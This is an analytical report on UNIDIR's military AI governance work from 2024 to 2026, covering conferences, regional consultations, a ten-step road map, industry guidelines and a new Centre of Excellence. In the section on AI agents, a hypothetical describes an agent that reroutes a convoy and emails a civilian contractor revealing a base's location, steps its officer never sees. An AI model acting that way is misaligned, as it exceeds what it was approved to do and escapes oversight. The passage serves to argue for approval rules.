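Several speakers described uses of AI far from the battlefield. Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry said that tens of thousands of military personnel had begun using public chatbots that were unsuitable for sensitive information. They had adopted the technology before there was a policy on it, and the ministry responded by building its own version without an internet connection.

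Avishan Bodjnoud, from the UN's peacekeeping department, presented a language model that would let peacekeepers search the records of 71 missions. Her team had ruled out using it to support real-time decisions because a model's training data stop at a certain date. This reason is weak, since users can give a model newer documents. Her team also required a human to stay in the decision loop because lives would depend on the result, a reason that holds even if the model is up to date.

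In December 2024 the UN General Assembly had adopted resolution 79/239, its first specifically on AI in the military domain. The resolution invited states and others to send the Secretary-General their views on the opportunities and risks, particularly in areas other than autonomous weapons. The deadline was 11 April 2025 (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), which gave participants two weeks after the conference to use what they had heard.

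UNIDIR also wrote a briefing note to help states prepare their views. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) provided background, points to consider and a reading list drawn from UNIDIR's research and selected outside work. They hoped that the Secretary-General's report would reflect a wider range of regions. That report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), came out in June and summarised the submissions.

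### Agreement and disagreement in 2025

In June 2026 UNIDIR published the *AISE Markers* series, three reports on the 2025 conference covering governance, technology and use cases. The reports attribute most points to the person who made them, so "agreement" usually means that several speakers said similar things, and it does not commit any state.

Speakers broadly agreed that armed forces already use AI, that existing international law applies to it, and that the technology is developing faster than international rules. They also thought there were already plenty of principles, but not enough specific guidance for the people who buy, test and command these systems.

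The technical speakers gave some idea of what that guidance might contain. Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *Benchmark II*, reported three kinds of test. Reliability tests check whether a system performs as its maker claims, robustness tests check whether it copes with unfamiliar inputs, and security tests check whether it withstands deliberate attack. A system that recognises vehicles might pass a reliability test on clear photographs, but fail a robustness test in snow and a security test when an enemy paints a misleading pattern on a lorry. Developers should test throughout development, because there is little time to repair faults found at the end.

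The sharpest disagreement was about the role of humans. In his message to the conference, the UN Secretary-General said that humans must always keep control over decision-making functions. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argued that what mattered was "appropriate human intention", which does not always require a human to press the button. *Benchmark III* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) also records the argument that the law of war contains no specific obligation to have a human involved. Another view was that a human can be a liability, because people commit violations.

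Davidovic suggested asking why a human is needed, what kind of involvement is required, and at which stage. The radar-hunting munition, though not her example, shows why the purpose matters. If the purpose is to know whom to hold responsible, it may be enough for an officer to approve the target library and sign the launch order. If the purpose is to protect civilians, somebody must also know who is near the radar when the munition arrives. A rule that requires only "human control" does not specify whether the signature is enough. Her questions would make such rules easier to apply, but they do not settle the underlying dispute over which purpose should come first.

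Participants also disagreed about where states should negotiate. Song Si-jin, South Korea's ambassador, presented REAIM as an incubator for ideas and "gradual norm development". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, favoured the UN as the inclusive forum, and Kozyulin warned that states left out of a process keep the incentive and the standing to contest its results. Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry instead criticised training for governments that covers only the risks of AI and sometimes leads towards bans. He said this leaves states unable to judge the technology for themselves.

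China's ambassador, Shen Jian, said that Beijing sees export controls on advanced technology as an attempt to contain China's development, and that they deepen distrust. Joon Baek of Columbia University, looking for ways to verify an agreement on AI, pointed out that software leaves no physical trace comparable to a nuclear test. Computer chips are easier to track because they have serial numbers, come from a few manufacturers and already fall under export controls. Tracking chips, his most promising route to verification, therefore relies partly on the kind of controls that Shen said deepen distrust. Baek thought that trust had to come before verification and recommended starting with confidence-building measures.

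The reports left several questions open for the next conference, including how reliable a system must be before an army may use it and who should check. Testing systems one at a time may also miss failures that appear only when an army connects them, a problem similar to the hidden interactions described in UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents. The reports also left open how much human involvement states should require for AI outside weapons, particularly for AI agents.

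### The second conference and the first UN exchanges

By the second conference, states had begun to discuss these matters at the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges on the Secretary-General's report. The exchanges took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Non-governmental organisations also took part, including Privacy International, which brought recommendations on human rights.

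The resolution, as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, asked states to share perspectives in the exchanges, which were not negotiations. It asked UNODA to write a factual summary for the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A July analysis, GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), described the potential for a single, more permanent forum on military AI. It listed the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make rules together as the obstacles.

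UNIDIR held its second conference on 18–19 June 2026, immediately after the exchanges. The 2025 conference had come just before governments submitted their written views. In 2026 the speakers could respond to the states' discussion but could not help states prepare for it, although UNIDIR had published the *AISE Markers* reports and run webinars beforehand.

The programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) replaced the six priorities with a day on technology and a day on governance. It gave more room to practical and commercial questions. One panel discussed the role of investors, and another, which included Microsoft and the European arms companies Helsing and Kongsberg, discussed how international norms reach industry. Other talks covered deepfakes of prisoners of war and cyberattacks that exploit AI agents. Diplomats from Russia, Brazil and Egypt spoke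 on one closing panel, and the ambassadors of China, France and South Korea spoke on the other. As in 2025, the programme listed no US government official.

Companies' larger role makes the question of neutrality more pressing. Palantir, which supplies data software to armed forces, gave a demonstration called "Building blocks for AI Governance", and Advai presented its platform for evaluating and buying military AI. Such sessions can show diplomats how testing works in practice. They also let companies present their products as answers to the problems under discussion, in front of officials who may influence what their governments buy.

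UNIDIR says that the 2026 conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but does not explain what counts as reaching someone. This number does not measure attendance, so it cannot be compared with the 2025 figure of nearly 500 participants and does not show that the conference grew.

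## Guidance for states and companies, and a permanent centre, 2024–2026

UNIDIR had already begun writing practical guidance when speakers at the 2025 conference said it was lacking. The work started with consultations in which governments described their needs. UNIDIR then advised states and, later, companies.

### Two rounds of regional consultations

The Netherlands and South Korea, with regional partners, held five consultations in the first half of 2024, before the REAIM summit in Seoul. Officials met in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and once online. UNIDIR's report on the consultations, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024), identified six points of convergence and five main points of divergence, which appeared within regions as well as between them. States also differed on what counts as military. Some armed forces prepare only for combat, while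 others also guard borders, fight organised crime or take medical supplies to rural areas.

Spain joined the two organisers for a second round of meetings between May and December 2025, before the summit in A Coruña. The meetings took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina (2026) reported on them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. The United States took part in the Geneva meeting, although neither UNIDIR conference had a US official on its programme.

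The biggest change between the rounds was in what states had done domestically. States in every region reported progress on AI strategies or defence policies and could describe practices that worked in procurement, legal review and training. In 2024 states generally acknowledged that the private sector was important, but a year later participants described companies' choices about design, data, testing and maintenance as decisive. They also raised more concerns, including armed groups with AI, escalation between nuclear-armed states and insecure supply chains.

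The 2024 participants had recommended a table-top exercise, so UNIDIR ran one at each meeting in 2025. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups worked through a fictional scenario. They set requirements for buying three kinds of system (electronic warfare, surveillance by drone swarms, and decision support) and then discussed how to respond to an incident. Afina concluded that the design of a system's interface and the records kept about it affect whether anyone can be held accountable later.

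She also took the national progress as evidence of the "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue, but this evidence is weak. States were reporting on themselves, and many would probably have written AI policies anyway as the technology spread. South Korea and Spain, which paid for the study, also had an interest in the REAIM process it assessed. The change in concerns may partly reflect where people met. None of the in-person meetings in 2024 was in South Asia. The Islamabad meeting, where AI and nuclear escalation came up, took place about five weeks after India and Pakistan had exchanged missile and drone strikes.

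Priorities still differed by region in 2025. African states focused on armed groups acquiring AI. Many states in Latin America and the Caribbean wanted international talks to deal mainly with risks. Some objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity" because they thought this contradicted responsible use. Other participants listed AI in weapon systems among the benefits. Both groups could accept a guideline on testing, but they would struggle to agree on the purpose of military AI.

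### The ten-step road map

In July 2025, while the second round was under way, UNIDIR published a road map for states, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). It proposes ten steps, at levels from the UN down to individual armed forces.

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. UN process | UN member states | Discuss all military uses of AI in one place; agree on principles, then voluntary norms |
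| 2. Regional work | Bodies such as the African Union and the EU | Write regional guidelines and share good practice |
| 3. Cross-regional dialogue | Regional bodies in partnership | Compare lessons and possibly align approaches |
| 4. National strategy | Governments | Decide which uses to pursue or avoid, and under what rules |
| 5. Oversight | Governments | Set up steering and ethics bodies; repeat legal reviews before deployment |
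| 6. Transparency and accountability | Governments and defence organisations | Keep logs, report malfunctions, investigate accidents |
| 7. Data | Defence organisations and regulators | Check, update, protect and eventually destroy data |
| 8. Life-cycle management | Defence organisations and contractors | Assess risks from design to retirement |
| 9. Training | Defence organisations | Teach staff what a system can do and how it was tested |
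| 10. Operational guidelines | Armed forces | Update doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement |

The road map's subtitle describes it as "evidence-based", and most of that evidence comes from UNIDIR's own earlier research and consultations. The evidence explains the problems better than it shows that the remedies work.

The argument for the data step is that military data are often scarce or biased. If most of the combatants in a drone's training images are men, for instance, its software may mistake a civilian man for a fighter. Persi Paoli and colleagues inferred such risks partly from civilian systems, as UNIDIR had done in 2018.

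The case for repeated review, in the fifth and eighth steps, is stronger. Armed forces traditionally test a prototype, test it again in operational conditions and then expect it to keep behaving the same way. UNIDIR's earlier studies had explained why that expectation may fail for systems that keep learning or move to a new setting. An army that buys a system from an ally therefore can't rely on tests the ally carried out on its own terrain.

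The law of war requires states to investigate suspected violations. The logs in the sixth step would help them do this with opaque systems, because investigators need a record of what a system did if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning.

The same step would make commanders responsible for AI systems "just as with human subordinates". This leaves open the paradox that Holland Michel described in 2021. Commanders are generally liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. That standard may not cover faults that no test revealed.

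As the first and most ambitious step, Persi Paoli and colleagues proposed a single UN process in which states would agree on principles and later turn them into a code of conduct or political declaration, with technical documents on matters such as testing. They argued that separate bodies on cyber operations, autonomous weapons and other topics leave gaps between them. They pointed out that states had already reached consensus on AI principles at UNESCO, in the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the GGE. In the GGE, however, agreement on principles did not lead quickly to rules.

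### Confidence-building measures

States could take some measures before they agree on rules. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggested that states voluntarily exchange information, notify one another of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, form joint groups of technical experts on safety, and report incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them.

Notification is probably the easiest to justify. If a state sends a swarm of drones along a disputed border as an exercise, a neighbour that has had no warning may take the swarm for an attack. If the neighbour's air defences react automatically, it has little time to find out what is happening. A message the day before could prevent the mistake and takes almost no effort to send.

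Incident reports would be harder to obtain, because a state that explains how its system failed may also show an enemy how to make it fail again. Governments might therefore report only faults they have already repaired. Experts could share testing methods more freely, because a method need not reveal a particular system's weaknesses.

The major powers have some interest in such measures. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), mentioned a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security.

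That month UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) also drew on cybersecurity for lessons about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Experience in that field is mixed. In 2015 states endorsed voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. The norms gave victims agreed grounds for protest, but attacks on power grids continued.

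### What a national strategy has to settle

The road map's fourth step grew out of a longer project. UNIDIR published its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* in October 2024. UNIDIR noted that most national AI policies at the time left out security and defence or barely mentioned them, even though the UN Secretary-General had urged states to develop strategies for responsible AI.

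According to the road map, a national strategy should set out the country's aims, the uses it will pursue or avoid, who oversees them, and how it will comply with international law. It should also include rules on data and testing, and specify who will carry it out and when they will review it. The science and justice ministries should help write it, along with outside experts.

A coastal state might want software to identify smugglers' boats in drone footage. It would have to decide whether the software may only alert a patrol or may also recommend the use of force. Someone would have to check that the training images include local fishing boats, and someone would need the authority to suspend the system if an update made it worse.

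The state must also decide which law applies to its crews' work. The road map divides military operations into armed conflict, other operations that require force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. The law of war applies only in armed conflict. A navy that chases smugglers in peacetime must follow human rights law, which limits lethal force more strictly. If this state copied a major power's wartime targeting policy, it would give its crews the wrong rules. This is a good reason for UNIDIR to tell states which questions to answer rather than give them a model strategy.

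UNIDIR published the final text of its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* on 19 October 2026. The guidelines cover technical, legal and political considerations. States with few specialists probably have the most to gain from them. These states are also the most likely to produce a strategy and then lack the staff to apply it, so the road map's emphasis on action plans and regular reviews is important.

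### Guidelines for companies

Companies make many of the decisions that determine how a military system behaves, often long before an army deploys it. UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) argues that this is why states need a shared framework for responsible companies. UNIDIR is developing one with the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, it will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, and clarify for governments what responsible procurement looks like.

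UNIDIR (2026) announced that it had "launched" the framework at the REAIM summit in February, which in practice meant that drafting had begun. In October, ABC News reported that UNIDIR was still developing the framework and planned to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week.

UNIDIR has identified design, data practices, testing, and support after deployment as the stages that matter. The eighth step of the road map, addressed to contractors as well as armed forces, gives an idea of what guidelines for these stages might contain. Developers would make design choices that help users comply with the law, and would test and verify the system throughout development. Once the system was in use, people would monitor it and be able to override it. There would also be a plan for retiring it, so that old systems do not end up with armed groups.

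Companies are not obliged to follow the guidelines, even if they helped to write them. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and UNIDIR says that contributing implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. Competition also discourages compliance, because a firm that pays for winter trials has to charge more than a rival that skips them.

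Governments could solve much of this problem as customers, because a voluntary guideline becomes binding on a supplier once a defence ministry writes it into a contract. The guideline must be precise to be useful in this way. A ministry can enforce a duty to test a system in every climate where it expects to use it and to hand over the results, but it can hardly enforce a promise to "test appropriately". Companies have an obvious interest in vaguer wording, so it matters who drafts the guidelines.

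### AI agents

Stage-by-stage guidance is harder to apply to AI agents. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025), an invitation to an event in New York, defined agentic AI as systems designed to pursue objectives and act autonomously to achieve them, as well as analyse information. UNIDIR's paper *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) covered what these systems can do, the risks they pose to international peace and security, and ways to strengthen safeguards.

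UNIDIR's 2018 primer treated autonomy as something people grant to a machine. With an AI agent, people may grant it once, at the start, for steps that nobody has listed. Suppose an officer asks an agent to get fuel to a forward base by morning. The agent checks the stocks, reroutes a convoy and sends a civilian contractor an email that reveals the base's location. Each step serves the goal, but an officer who approves only the finished plan might never see the email.

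Approving every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. It might be more workable to require approval only for particular kinds of action, such as sending any message outside the military network. This resembles the step-by-step approach of the 2021 exercises, except that nobody knows an agent's steps in advance.

### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026, the last day of the UN's informal exchanges on military AI. That morning it hosted a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan (UNIDIR, 2026). The centre is now the umbrella for the institute's AI work (interview in UNIDIR, *A new home for AI governance*, 2026). Its three "pillars" are knowledge (research), dialogue (meetings) and action (training and practical tools).

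UNIDIR manages the centre, with advice from a council of experts and a consultative forum. The team UNIDIR lists consists of the institute's director, Robin Geiss, and eight members of its Security and Technology Programme. The centre is therefore largely a new structure for existing work, and Geiss said that it "consolidates and scales" what UNIDIR was already doing. One planned product, a lexicon of AI and security terms, goes back to the 2024 RAISE policy brief. Another project, on the misuse of AI by armed groups, addresses the main concern of African states in the 2025 consultations.

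The funding may be the bigger change. ABC News reported Geiss as saying that the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The programme's earlier government donors were nearly all US allies, so Russian and Chinese contributions would make it harder to dismiss the centre as a Western project. ABC News did not report the amounts. If the contributions were only token sums, they would show that the five governments want a connection with the centre, but would not make it financially independent of its larger donors.

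### The forum and the problem of fragmentation

Geiss announced that the centre's forum would launch on 22 October 2026. The Associated Press called it "the first international forum for key players" to address military AI, but found Geiss vague about what it would do.

The REAIM summits and RAISE had already brought together governments, companies and researchers, so the claim to be first is wrong if it means the first international meeting place for them. The same story's narrower claim, that the centre is the UN's first permanent platform on these issues, is more plausible. Unlike RAISE, the forum is also open to anyone committed to the subject.

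UNIDIR now invites governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society groups to join the forum. The invitation suggests that the launch went ahead, but it does not confirm that the forum has met, and the forum's practical tasks are still unclear. In November UNIDIR advertised an event on the centre's first six months.

One objection is that military AI already has too many forums. A small country may have one or two diplomats in Geneva to follow the GGE, the REAIM summits, the UN exchanges and UNIDIR's conference, along with every other disarmament subject. Each new meeting favours governments and companies that can afford to send someone.

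Geiss replied in the launch interview that the problem is parallel efforts that do not connect. He wanted better coordination, not a single framework. UNIDIR says the centre will complement existing initiatives by providing continuity between time-limited processes, linking military and other discussions of AI, and making it easier for developing countries to take part.

This answer works better for the centre than for the forum. A lexicon, a training course or a good summary of what happened elsewhere can save a small delegation time. A forum takes more of a delegation's time, unless members can use it to prepare for other negotiations or to avoid attending some of them. Only states, not UNIDIR, can merge the existing processes. The June exchanges could lead to a single UN forum, which would be close to the first step of UNIDIR's road map. If states create one, the centre could supply it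 with research and training. If they do not, the centre will have to connect processes that their members have chosen to keep separate.
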